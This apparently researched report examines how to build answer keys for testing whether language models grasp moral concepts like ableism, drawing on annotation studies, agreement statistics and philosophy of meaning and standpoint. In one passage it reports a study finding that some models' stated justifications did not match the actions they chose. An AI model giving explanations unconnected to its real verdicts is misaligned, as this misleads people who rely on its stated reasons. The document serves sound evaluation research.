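# Using community members' judgments as the answer key when testing whether a language model has a moral concept

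## What is a moral concept test, and where does its answer key come from?

A moral concept test is a set of cases and questions meant to show whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can apply and explain a moral concept as the people who use that concept do. One such concept is ableism, which is discrimination and prejudice against disabled people, rooted in the belief that typical abilities are superior. A test question might be whether it is ableist to call someone "wheelchair-bound". Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, list the phrase among those that sound neutral to some people but present disability as a restriction. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a short story about Emily, a blind woman who makes her morning coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell fills the room.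 A third of their disabled participants called the sentence about her accomplishment ableist, citing among other things its excessive praise for an everyday task.

Whoever builds the test has to decide which answers count as correct, and that choice can change which model looks better. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, asked disabled and non-disabled people to rate social media comments for ableism on a ten-point scale. On the comments that the researchers had classed as ableist, disabled raters averaged 7.15 and non-disabled raters 6.19. Google's Gemini Flash averaged 5.49 and Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 7.34. Averages are a crude basis for comparison, but on these figures Llama is closer to the disabled raters (0.19 points off, versus 1.66 for Gemini), while Gemini is closer to the non-disabled raters (0.70 off, versus 1.15 for Llama).

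In this report, a moral concept is one that both classifies conduct, speech or character and evaluates it morally. Calling a remark ableist, for example, both classifies it and faults it. Members are people who belong to the community that uses the concept, and everyone else is an outsider. An application judgment is a member's or outsider's statement that the concept does or doesn't fit a particular case. A test's reference standard is the source of the judgments used to score the model, and the answer key is what the designer derives from that source. One reference standard can yield several keys. If the designer takes the majority verdict of Smith and colleagues' participants, the key for Emily's sentence is "not ableist". If the designer keeps the proportions, the key is "33% ableist", and a model that answers "arguably" looks less wrong.

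### Defining, applying and explaining

A test can check whether a model can define the word, apply it to new cases, and explain why it applies or doesn't. Definitions are the easiest to collect but the weakest evidence. Advocacy groups and style guides publish definitions of ableism, and a model trained on a lot of public text may reproduce one without being able to apply it well.

Teachers treat a good definition as a sign that a student has understood a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and may fail for models. Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, including definitions, examples and near misses. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. People misread concepts in few and regular ways.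 For example, someone who believes that a haiku runs 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of well-chosen questions, called a keystone, can therefore rule out every misreading that people actually have, so a person who answers all of them correctly must hold f*. The same inference works for a language model only if models misread concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise a model can pass the keystone and still lack the concept, which is the "potemkin understanding" of the title.

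They then looked for such cases. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology (such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy) and got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time to produce an example under given constraints, and 40% of the time to edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. In yes/no classification, the models were wrong on more than a quarter of the items (a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing). Models that also had to classify several examples correctly before being credited with a concept did only modestly better on later questions. Some models were also inconsistent in judging their own examples. GPT-4o misjudged about a third of the examples it had produced, while DeepSeek-R1 misjudged only about 2%.

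None of the 32 concepts is a moral one, and all seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may be a poor guide to current systems. The comparison with people is also thin. Mancoridis and colleagues made it by reading through the models' failures and judging that nobody who understood the concept would make them. The size of the gap surely varies with the model and the set-up. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports that in a simulated market GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in about 30% of tasks and carried it out in none, while GPT-5-mini, in one experimental condition, did both equally often. Despite these limits, we can infer the other two abilities from a model's ability to define a concept only if we assume something about how models go wrong, and somebody has to check that assumption.

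Members of a community can share a definition of a moral concept and still disagree about which cases it covers. All 110 disabled people in Smith and colleagues' first study agreed, at least somewhat, with a printed definition of ableism, but they differed considerably over which sentences it covered. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that there is a single correct f*, which is harmless for rhyme schemes. For ableism, the test designer lacks one and has to use the reference standard instead.

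Cases that test application also need to avoid pointing out which features matter morally. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in two experiments, which MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarises. On ethical vignettes from published datasets, GPT-4o scored significantly higher than non-expert people on four of five measures. On newly written scenarios, which hid the morally relevant features among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded wording, several models did significantly worse than people. The older vignettes had made the task easier by pointing out what mattered. An ableism test whose cases contain words like "pitied" or "patronised" would have the same problem.

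A model's explanation may be fluent and still have nothing to do with its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that in some of them the stated justification did not match the chosen action. Researchers seldom test for this. According to *Position* (2026), a review by Snoswell and colleagues found that when evaluators look at a model's justifications at all, they typically check for consistency or invented facts, or collect subjective ratings, and do not ask whether the reasoning supports the decision. One way to test this is to change the feature that the explanation names. For example, a model might call the sentence about Emily ableist because it treats making coffee as an achievement. If her sense of accomplishment is replaced with a sense of calm, as Smith and colleagues suggest a correction might do, the verdict should change. If it stays the same, the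 verdict did not depend on the reason the model gave.

### What a score could show

Suppose a model agrees with disabled raters on nine cases in ten. Someone might conclude that it predicts what disabled people say, that it has the concept of ableism, or that its judgments are morally right. These are different claims, but people easily confuse them.

The score directly supports the claim about prediction, and only for cases like those in the test and members like those who supplied the key. How local such success can be is clear from Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, who scored 13 models in six languages against majority verdicts from native speakers of each. The weighted F1 score, a measure of matching on which 1 is perfect, was 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi. (The models also had to read and reason in Hindi, so the drop mixes weaker language skills with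 whatever they failed to grasp about Hindi speakers' moral judgments.)

Here, a model has a moral concept if it can apply the concept to unfamiliar cases and explain it as community members would. This doesn't require moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and answer for what one does, but it does require more than often matching members' judgments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues, in a road-map for evaluating moral competence, call the facsimile problem, which is that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. A model trained on thousands of posts in which disabled people object to "wheelchair-bound" would judge that phrase correctly in either case. New cases, altered cases and pointed follow-up questions help to tell the two apart. *Measuring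 AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses follow-up questions, on the theory that a facsimile should break down when someone challenges the individual steps of its argument.

Even perfect agreement with community members would not establish that a model's verdicts are morally right. A historian can learn to apply "heresy" exactly as a medieval inquisitor did, and so have the concept and predict his verdicts, while finding every punishment he imposed outrageous. Similarly, a model that matched disabled people's judgments about ableism perfectly would have the concept without necessarily endorsing those judgments. Its verdicts might also be right, but showing that would take moral argument about the cases.

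Test builders have often confused what people judge to be right with what is right. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, surveyed 45 datasets and sorted them using the philosophical distinction between descriptive ethics, which records how people judge, and normative ethics, which asks what is right and derives its answers from principles. Many developers collect ordinary people's judgments, which is descriptive work, and then report a model's "accuracy" against them, as though those judgments were morally correct. Clausen and colleagues prefer the word "agreement". Their point that even a perfectly representative sample would not provide correct moral answers also applies to samples of community members.

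### Who supplies the answers

The developers of a test can write the answer key themselves, as Phutane and colleagues did when they sorted their comments into ableist and non-ableist before anyone rated them. They can also ask academic experts, usually philosophers or psychologists, hire general crowdworkers through a platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which is quick and cheap, or ask community members. Crowdsourced judgments dominate in practice. Clausen and colleagues trace the vast majority of the datasets they surveyed back to three, all built mainly from Reddit posts and crowdwork.

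Their sharpest criticism is of the tasks developers give crowd workers. ETHICS, one of those three datasets, was meant to capture utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and justice, but Mechanical Turk workers in North America and Britain wrote its scenarios. Clausen and colleagues find that the resulting examples look more like etiquette, personal preference or common sense than applications of a moral theory, and they advise against giving such work to laypeople.

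Most members are laypeople on the survey's definition, since they have no special training in the relevant academic fields. But the criticism loses its force when a disabled person says whether a remark is ableist, because she is applying her own concept and doesn't have to turn Kant's ethics into test items. The criticism regains its force when a designer gives members a scholar's definition and asks them to apply it. Phutane and colleagues gave their raters a definition drawn from academic work on ableism, and Smith and colleagues gave theirs one from a disability advocacy organisation along with a longer one of their own. Answers collected this way reflect both the members' concept and the supplied wording, in unknown proportions.

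### Measuring agreement

A designer needs to measure agreement twice: among the members, to see whether their answers support a single key, and between the model and the key. Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. It has an obvious weakness, which is that two people who answer at random will agree on a good many cases. Agreement coefficients correct for this. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

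κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept to their own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but spread the answers over the cases at random. With yes-rates a and b, pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for worse.

Now let two members judge 100 remarks. Each says "ableist" to 95 of them, and they agree on 90.

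| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 90 | 5 |
| Rater A: no | 5 | 0 |

Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The two people agree on 90% of the remarks, which is slightly less than expected by chance. If each had said "yes" to half the remarks, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

The bottom right cell of the table is empty because the raters never agreed that a remark was *not* ableist, so the test contains no evidence that they draw the line in the same place. People sometimes dismiss low values of kappa as a defect in the statistic, but here the set of cases was too lopsided to tell. A model that answered "yes" to everything would match either rater on 95% of these remarks, with a kappa of exactly 0. Phutane and colleagues' collection holds 175 comments they classed as ableist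 and 25 they did not, so a model that called every comment ableist would match the researchers' sorting 87.5% of the time. Designers who report agreement should also report the counts behind it and include plenty of cases to which the concept plainly does not apply.

With more than two raters, Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula but takes pₒ from pairs of raters. If five of fifteen people say "yes" to a sentence and ten say "no", 55 of the 105 possible pairs agree, so that sentence contributes 0.52. Averaging over all sentences gives pₒ, and the pooled shares of each answer, squared and added up, give pₑ. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

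α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same case, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha can be calculated with missing ratings, which matters when each member judges only some of the cases. The designer can also choose how to measure the distance between answers, so that a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale count as a smaller disagreement than a 2 and a 9. Alpha doesn't solve the problem of lopsided answers, and for the two raters above it is also about −0.05.

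In Smith and colleagues' first study, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.175 among people with reduced mobility to 0.396 among people with intellectual or learning disabilities. Smith and colleagues attribute the low values to the subjectivity of the task, and they may well be right. But an unbalanced set of sentences would also lower kappa, so we can't confirm their explanation from the coefficients alone.

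## Why should the people who use a concept decide what falls under it?

A designer who uses disabled people's judgments as the answer key for testing a model on ableism should be able to say why the key comes from them and not from philosophers, crowdworkers or the design team. Philosophers have developed several relevant arguments, about how words get their meanings, about concepts that both describe and evaluate, and about what people learn from being wronged. None of these philosophers had answer keys in mind, so in every case below the step from their conclusions to a key has to be added, and that step is the part that most often has problems.

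### Meaning and communal practice

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, imagines a man who has had arthritis for years. He correctly believes that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

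Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, aches and history of hearing and using the word, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments too. There, what he tells his doctor could be true. Burge adds that in this community the man probably has no beliefs about arthritis, since his word covers a wider range of ailments and he has no other word for the narrower one. The two cases differ only in how other people use the word, so the contents of his thoughts must depend partly on that use.

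Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He says he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. But he still means elms when he says "elm", because he relies on other English speakers who can tell the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. People who wear gold rings need the word "gold", but they don't need to know how to test for gold as long as a "special subclass of speakers" does.

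Applied to ableism, the argument runs:

1. Which cases a word covers depends on how the speaker's community uses it, and not only on what the speaker has in mind.
2. For "ableism", the community whose use matters is disabled people.
3. So a test of whether a model applies the word correctly should take its key from disabled people's use.

Philosophers have disputed how much the arthritis case proves about thought. Michael McKinsey, for example, questions whether it shows that the contents of people's beliefs depend on their social surroundings. A test designer can mostly ignore that dispute, because an answer key depends only on the claim about words.

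The bigger difficulty is that the ordinary speakers in both examples don't know what their own words cover. The man with arthritis is a full member of his linguistic community, but if asked whether he had arthritis in his thigh, he would have wrongly said yes. Polling a thousand people who, like Putnam, can't tell an elm from a beech wouldn't show which trees are elms. The practice that fixes a word's meaning includes correcting people and accepting correction, which a survey of first answers leaves out.

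In the arthritis example, the patient makes the mistake, and the doctor who corrects him may never have had arthritis. Authority over a concept goes to whoever the community relies on, whether or not they have experienced what the concept describes. The second premise is still easy to defend for a Yoruba term such as *omoluabi*, a person of good character, because Yoruba speakers are the community that uses the word. But many non-disabled people also use the English word "ableism", including scholars and lawyers who write about it. To give disabled people the last word on it, we need a reason that neither Burge nor Putnam supplies.

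How much people defer to others about what a word applies to is an empirical question. For some words, such as Putnam's example, "chair", they don't defer at all. If "ableist" works like "chair", a designer can ask any member, but if it works like "gold", the designer has to find the members (or elders, or other recognised authorities) on whom the rest rely. The designer could find out by trying to correct people. For example, the designer could go back to Smith and colleagues' participants and show the objectors' reasons to those who had seen nothing ableist in the sentence about Emily's coffee. If most of them changed their answer, as the man with arthritis did, their first answers were a poor guide to their concept. If they kept their answer, they and the objectors probably have different standards for what counts as ableist, and neither group is deferring to the other.

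Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, answers the objection that the man may understand "arthritis" perfectly well and simply hold a different theory of the disease, one that doctors might later accept. She replies that the storyteller is free to stipulate that arthritis affects only joints, and that the objection confuses what the people in the story can tell with what the storyteller knows. That seems right, but a test designer is in the position of the people in the story. When one member in ten calls a remark ableist, the designer cannot stipulate whether that member has misunderstood the word or has noticed something that the other nine missed.

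### Seeing the point of a concept

Many moral concepts both describe and evaluate, and philosophers call these thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thick concepts such as kind, selfish and cruel with thin ones such as good, bad, right and wrong, which describe little. An act can be bad in many ways, but it is selfish only if the agent gives herself some priority over others. "Ableist" also seems to be a thick concept.

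In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell used such concepts against philosophers who hold that a value judgment is a neutral description with an attitude attached. If they were right about courage, he argued, an outsider could learn which acts a community calls courageous "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". McDowell thought this impossible. Bernard Williams took a similar view in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the book that gave thick concepts their name. To get from there to an answer key, we can argue as follows:

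1. To extend a thick concept to new cases, a person has to understand its evaluative point, meaning what its users care about when they praise or condemn with it.
2. Members understand the point of their own concept, and outsiders often don't.
3. So on new cases, members' judgments make a better key than outsiders' do.

Croom (2010), in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, defends the first premise with examples. Suppose "courageous" applied to any act of strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps every crying baby in a hospital room so that he can read in quiet would then count as courageous. Adding that the determination must be of an appropriate kind doesn't help, because deciding what is appropriate takes an evaluative outlook, which the neutral description was meant to do without.

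The same problem arises with ableism. A list of warning signs might include "praises a disabled person for an everyday task". Someone who used only the list would flag a therapist who congratulates a man on making his first cup of coffee since his stroke. Such praise usually grates because it implies low expectations of disabled people, and someone who understood that would probably not flag the therapist.

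Still, these examples don't show that an outsider could never get by on neutral descriptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, some neutral description might fit everything a community calls courageous without being part of the word's meaning, just as "H₂O" fits all water. Somebody might discover that description by studying cases. Philosophers on McDowell's side reply that there is no such neutral pattern, because the things we call courageous resemble one another only in ways that matter to someone who shares the community's evaluative outlook. A language model has read far more verdicts than any person, but its success on new cases would be ambiguous evidence, because it might have found a neutral pattern or picked up the evaluative one from the complaints and explanations in its training data.

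The argument is also about who understands a concept, not who belongs to the community that uses it. The outsider in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example cannot engage, even in imagination, with the sexual morality behind the word "lewd". But many people who reject that morality can still say what their grandmothers would have called lewd. Similarly, a non-disabled woman who has been married to a blind man for thirty years may fully understand the point of "ableist".

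So outsiders may write the key if they understand what members care about, and we can check this by having them predict members' verdicts on new cases. An outsider whose predictions are accurate can probably write a decent key for similar cases, although we need members' own verdicts to know whether the predictions are accurate. Many developers would start with little understanding of what members care about. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, note that the organisations behind multilingual models may employ few speakers of the languages they model. They recommend that developers first learn those speakers' perspectives.

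Models may have the same problem. Farid and colleagues analysed the explanations that one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, gave for its verdicts on moral dilemmas in six languages. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, dominated in five of them, and duties came first only in Hindi. A model that brings much the same outlook to Arabic, Chinese and Spanish seems rather like McDowell's outsider. But this is weak evidence, because another model classified the explanations, and the dilemmas were general ones that didn't depend on any single community's concept.

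### Naming a wrong

Standpoint theory gives a reason to prefer disabled people's judgments over those of even well-informed outsiders. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed the theory in the 1980s, drawing on the Marxist idea that workers can see things about the economy that their employers have no need to notice.

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes the case of Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University. A senior professor there repeatedly touched her and once kissed her against her will. She fell ill from the stress, asked for a transfer, didn't get one and left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to say why she had left and, at a loss, cited personal reasons. The office turned her down. In 1975 she met a group of women who compared experiences and found that they all had similar stories. They settled on the name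 "sexual harassment" for what had happened to them.

Fricker calls what Wood had suffered hermeneutical injustice. There was no shared concept for an important part of her experience, and the reason was that women had had too little say in forming the concepts that everybody used. The professor lacked the concept as well, but that did him no harm. Combined with standpoint theory, the example suggests this argument:

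1. People who regularly undergo a wrong meet more instances of it than others do, and have more reason to notice what the instances have in common.
2. Disabled people are in this position with respect to ableism.
3. So their judgments are better evidence of what ableism covers than the judgments of people who never face it.

The harassment case supports the first premise, but Wood had the experience before she had the concept. If a researcher had surveyed women office workers one at a time in 1970, many might have given answers like "flirting" or "that's just how he is". Women formed the concept by discussing their experiences with each other. Standpoint theorists generally accept this, and hold that people achieve a standpoint by thinking together about their situation, not automatically by being a woman or being disabled. An online survey of people who have never discussed ableism with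 anyone collects their experience without that shared thinking.

People's experience is also narrower than the categories designers use to recruit them. A blind man may know no more about using a wheelchair than a sighted one, so the argument supports giving his verdict on "wheelchair-bound" extra weight only if he has learned something general from being blind about how people treat disability, as he may well have. People can also absorb prejudice against themselves. A woman who has heard all her life that she should be grateful for help may find nothing wrong with a remark that presumes her gratitude. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's related complaint about which members of a group get listened to is also relevant to recruitment.

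Standpoint theorists can answer that members needn't be infallible, as long as they are right more often than other judges would be. That is a fair reply, but it needs evidence, and differences in ratings don't provide it. Phutane and colleagues' disabled raters may have given higher scores because they noticed more, or because they used the top of the scale more freely. Stronger evidence would be that non-disabled people tended to change their minds when a disabled person explained a verdict, while few disabled people changed theirs when a non-disabled person did the explaining, though politeness could produce the same result.

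The people who first name a wrong don't gain permanent authority over what the name covers. In 1986 the US Supreme Court recognised sexual harassment as a form of sex discrimination, and lawyers now apply the legal concept in their work, so a test of that concept should use lawyers' judgments. If "ableism" acquires a settled legal meaning, there will be a legal concept to test as well as the existing one, with different people to consult about each.

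### Can a whole community be wrong?

Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. An English speaker in 1750 and everyone he knew might have called this liquid "water". Putnam thinks they would all have been wrong, because the word already referred to the liquid in our own lakes, and chemists would have taken about fifty years to discover the mistake.

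Sawyer retells a later thought experiment of Burge's in which a competent speaker comes to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious artefacts, and proposes reasonable tests of his theory. He is wrong, but he can pick out sofas as well as anyone, so Sawyer credits him with a full grasp of the concept. Someone who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas", by contrast, has only a partial grasp in her view. Even the most competent speakers could make the same kind of mistake as the man with the theory, and agree on a false account of what sofas are. This gives test designers a reason to trust members' verdicts more than their explanations.

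Verdicts can fail as well, when they rest on false beliefs about the case. An accusation of infidelity, to take the example in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection*, collapses if the accused person did not go back on any relevant agreement. Many people can share the same false belief. A popular story derives "handicap" from disabled beggars who held their caps in their hands, but the word comes from hand-in-cap, an old bartering game. Members who condemned the word only because of that story would be mistaken by their own standards, however many of them agreed. (People who dislike the word often have better reasons.)

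Sally Haslanger, in papers from 2005 and 2006, describes another way for a community to go wrong. She distinguishes the concept people think they are applying, which she calls the manifest concept, from the one their practice follows, the operative concept. A head teacher who invites "parents" to a meeting might define a parent as a child's mother or father, but in practice she also welcomes the grandmother or guardian who looks after the child.

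Members might define ableism as prejudice against anyone with a disability, but readily call remarks ableist when the target uses a wheelchair and rarely when the target has an intellectual disability. They may be misapplying the concept they defined, or correctly applying a narrower one. The answer key will reflect the narrower concept if it is based on their judgments, and the wider one if it is based on their definition. Haslanger also asks which concept people *should* use, given their purposes, and collecting more judgments cannot answer that question.

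For a test of whether a model uses a concept as members do, the errors that matter most in the key are verdicts that members would take back. A designer can look for these by stating the relevant facts in each case, pointing out pairs of verdicts that seem inconsistent, and asking again. Any revised answers should go into the key. If members stand by their original answers, the designer has good reason, though not proof, to think that those answers reflect their concept. Nobody in 1750 could have corrected a verdict about XYZ, however long they were questioned, and a key for ableism may similarly need revising when people learn something new.

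### Keys that record prejudice

Croom discusses Allan Gibbard's example of an invented tribe, the Kumi, who apply the word *gopa* to killing an outsider in the face of danger, and who glory in such killings. The Kumi are the right people to ask what counts as *gopa*. An answer key based on their judgments would accurately record their outlook, even though that outlook is horrible.

Real cases are usually less blatant. Suppose members of a community apply a term for good character more readily to generous men than to equally generous women, although nobody mentions sex when defining it. A test designer can detect this with pairs of cases that differ only in the person's sex, and then show members the results. Some may be embarrassed and correct themselves, in which case the bias was an error by their own standards. Others may insist that generosity counts for more in a man. The bias is then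 part of their concept, and a designer who removes it from the answer key is no longer testing for that concept.

It helps to ask members separately whether a concept applies and whether they share the evaluation that goes with it. Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind "chaste" can still say who counts as chaste. Without the separate question, her refusal to praise chastity might look like a failure to understand the word.

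### From members' verdicts to claims about a model

These arguments are unnecessary if a designer only wants to know whether a model predicts what disabled people say. Disabled people's answers would then be the right key even if every answer were mistaken.

The arguments about meaning and thick concepts matter when the designer wants to claim that the model has the concept. The argument from meaning supports an answer key based on what members say after correction and reflection, which may differ from their first answers. The argument from thick concepts supports using members' judgments only for new cases. If a test consists of familiar phrases such as "wheelchair-bound", a style guide might do just as well.

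Only the standpoint argument comes close to showing that the verdicts are morally right. If people who undergo a wrong are better at spotting it, their agreement that a remark is ableist is some evidence that the remark wrongs them. This applies to concepts people use to name what others do to them. It gives no reason to think the Kumi have special insight into killing, and it gives little support to judgments that use terms of good character, which people mostly apply to their neighbours.

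Even for ableism the evidence is indirect. T. M. Scanlon raises a more general doubt about thick concepts, which is that if we must be guided by an evaluative perspective to tell where a concept applies, it becomes less clear that our verdicts are objective. To show that treating Emily's morning coffee as an accomplishment wrongs her, someone has to give a reason, perhaps that it lowers what other people expect of her. If that reason is good, it's equally good when a sighted person gives it.

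## Who counts as a member, and do some members' judgments weigh more?

A test designer who wants disabled people's judgments has to decide whom to ask. Researchers have chosen raters because they have the relevant identity, because they use or care about the concept in daily life, or because others recognise them as competent with it. Many people meet all three criteria, so the criteria are easy to conflate.

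Being disabled, using the word "ableism" often, and being trusted on how to use it don't always go together. A man who loses most of his sight at seventy is disabled, but he may never have used the word and may not call himself disabled. A hearing sign-language interpreter who isn't disabled may use it every week, because she spends her days watching how hearing people treat her clients. A disabled blogger may use it constantly, but in ways that make other disabled people wince. When those people are unsure about the word, the person they call may be a retired discrimination lawyer who isn't disabled and seldom talks about ableism any more.

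The arguments for relying on members' judgments support asking different people here. If communal practice fixes what a word means, there is good reason to ask the interpreter, who uses "ableism" but is not disabled, and very little reason to ask the disabled man who never uses the word. But his claim is stronger than hers if people who undergo a wrong are better placed to notice it, at least once he has discussed his experiences with others. For a test of whether a model uses "ableism" as disabled people use it, the sensible default is to count only people who are disabled and use the word. People like the interpreter can then form a separate comparison group.

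Most researchers who want members' views recruit by identity, which survey companies can easily filter for, but some studies have also selected raters for interest or training. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) presents a collection of YouTube comments about the "cancelling" of celebrities (public campaigns to shun them). Its 57 raters were students, activists and researchers chosen for their interest in the phenomenon, and the pool was unbalanced on several demographic measures as a result. Smith and colleagues required raters to have both a disability and some training in the subject.

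### Does identity predict judgments?

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, openly used identity as a stand-in for expertise, because trained experts are scarce and expensive. Through a contractor, they recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 online news comments, producing 382,500 sets of ratings. A third of the comments were chosen because they mentioned African Americans, and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

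The overall differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, control raters would call about 19.3% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly on toxicity, and African American raters were slightly less likely than control raters to call a comment an insult. The widest gap was on threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times the African American pool's.

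These averages obscure disagreements between the pools that ran in both directions. One comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, and every LGBTQ rater but no control rater called it toxic. Four in five control raters, but no LGBTQ raters, objected to "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least a point on a four-point scale.

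With five raters in each pool, some gaps that wide will arise by chance. To know how many, we would have to split a single pool in two and compare the halves. Goyal and colleagues point out that 71% of the comments with wide gaps mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages matched. We would expect this if raters' identity affected their judgments, but also if raters within every pool disagreed more about comments that mention identity groups.

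Geography was also a weak predictor of people's judgments. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of 40 English comments each on a five-point scale and answer a questionnaire about their moral values. Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. People who scored higher on Care, a concern to spare others emotional and physical harm, tended to give higher ratings. The researchers concluded that moral values matter far more than geography.

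Their numbers don't support quite so strong a conclusion. The 39.5% covers all kinds of differences between individuals, including how freely they use the top of a scale. Each extra point of Care, relative to the average in a person's country, went with a rating 0.14 higher. Somebody two points above her country's average would therefore rate comments 0.28 higher, which is less than the 0.39 gap between the highest and lowest regions. The coefficient for a country's average Care score was larger, at 0.27, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The data do show that where a rater lives is a poor predictor of her ratings.

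Inferring what an individual will do from the average of her group is called the ecological fallacy. LGBTQ people might find homophobic comments more toxic on average, even if a particular lesbian does not. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, measured how much group membership helps predict individual raters' labels. They trained a model on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans, with a separate component for each rater. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, and compared the results with those from randomly assigned groups. The model did no better with the real groups than with the random ones. For women, it scored 62.25 out of 100 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. But the model had already learned from each rater's own labels, so group membership could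 add little new information.

A later experiment removed that advantage. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on ratings of offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and two other qualities. The full collection held 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. When the training data included a person's other ratings, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the model's predictions, and adding an ID number improved them much more. Neither helped with people who were not in the training data. The earlier gain had come mostly from people whose combination of attributes nobody else shared, because the model was using a description such as "Hispanic woman in her early forties with a degree" to identify an individual.

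These results are limited because the raters were all American and disability wasn't among the attributes. Fleisig and colleagues also reported the opposite in 2023. In their study, demographics improved predictions and rater IDs made them worse, and the conflict remains unexplained.

Later evidence mostly agrees with the studies from 2022 to 2024. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four large collections of ratings of harmful language, including the one from Davani's project. Their statistical model gives each rater a personal level of severity, so a group difference has to stand out against the differences between individuals. In two of the collections, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect by itself. In Davani's data, Care had a clear effect by itself in both of two random halves of the raters. In the fourth collection, the clearest predictors were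 whether a rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether she wanted it removed, which are close to being toxicity judgments themselves.

Maurer and colleagues did find that raters' characteristics mattered for particular kinds of comment. In one collection, hateful words affected older raters' ratings more than younger raters'. In Davani's data, women seemed to give higher ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution. However, only about half of the effects in Davani's data appeared in both halves of the data. The method also pushes small effects towards zero, so it may have missed modest ones.

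Two other recent studies also found that identity explains little of the overall variation. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports detectable but generally small associations between demographics and labels on election-related posts. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in labels of sexism. But Black raters' odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of White raters. If a White rater had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black rater would have about an 85% chance.

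The two findings are compatible if most tweets are clearly sexist or clearly not, whoever is asked, and the rater's identity makes a difference on the borderline. (The same analysis gives raters from Africa an odds ratio of 0.06. If the effects simply multiply, a Black rater from Africa would be *less* likely than a White rater elsewhere to see sexism, so "Black" is a poor category to carry from one country to another. Ratios that extreme can also come from very small groups.)

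All of this research concerns words that people in every community use, such as "toxic", "offensive" and "sexist". Membership may predict more when mainly one community uses a concept. Phutane and colleagues found a gap of about one point in ten between disabled and non-disabled raters, which is too little evidence to settle that.

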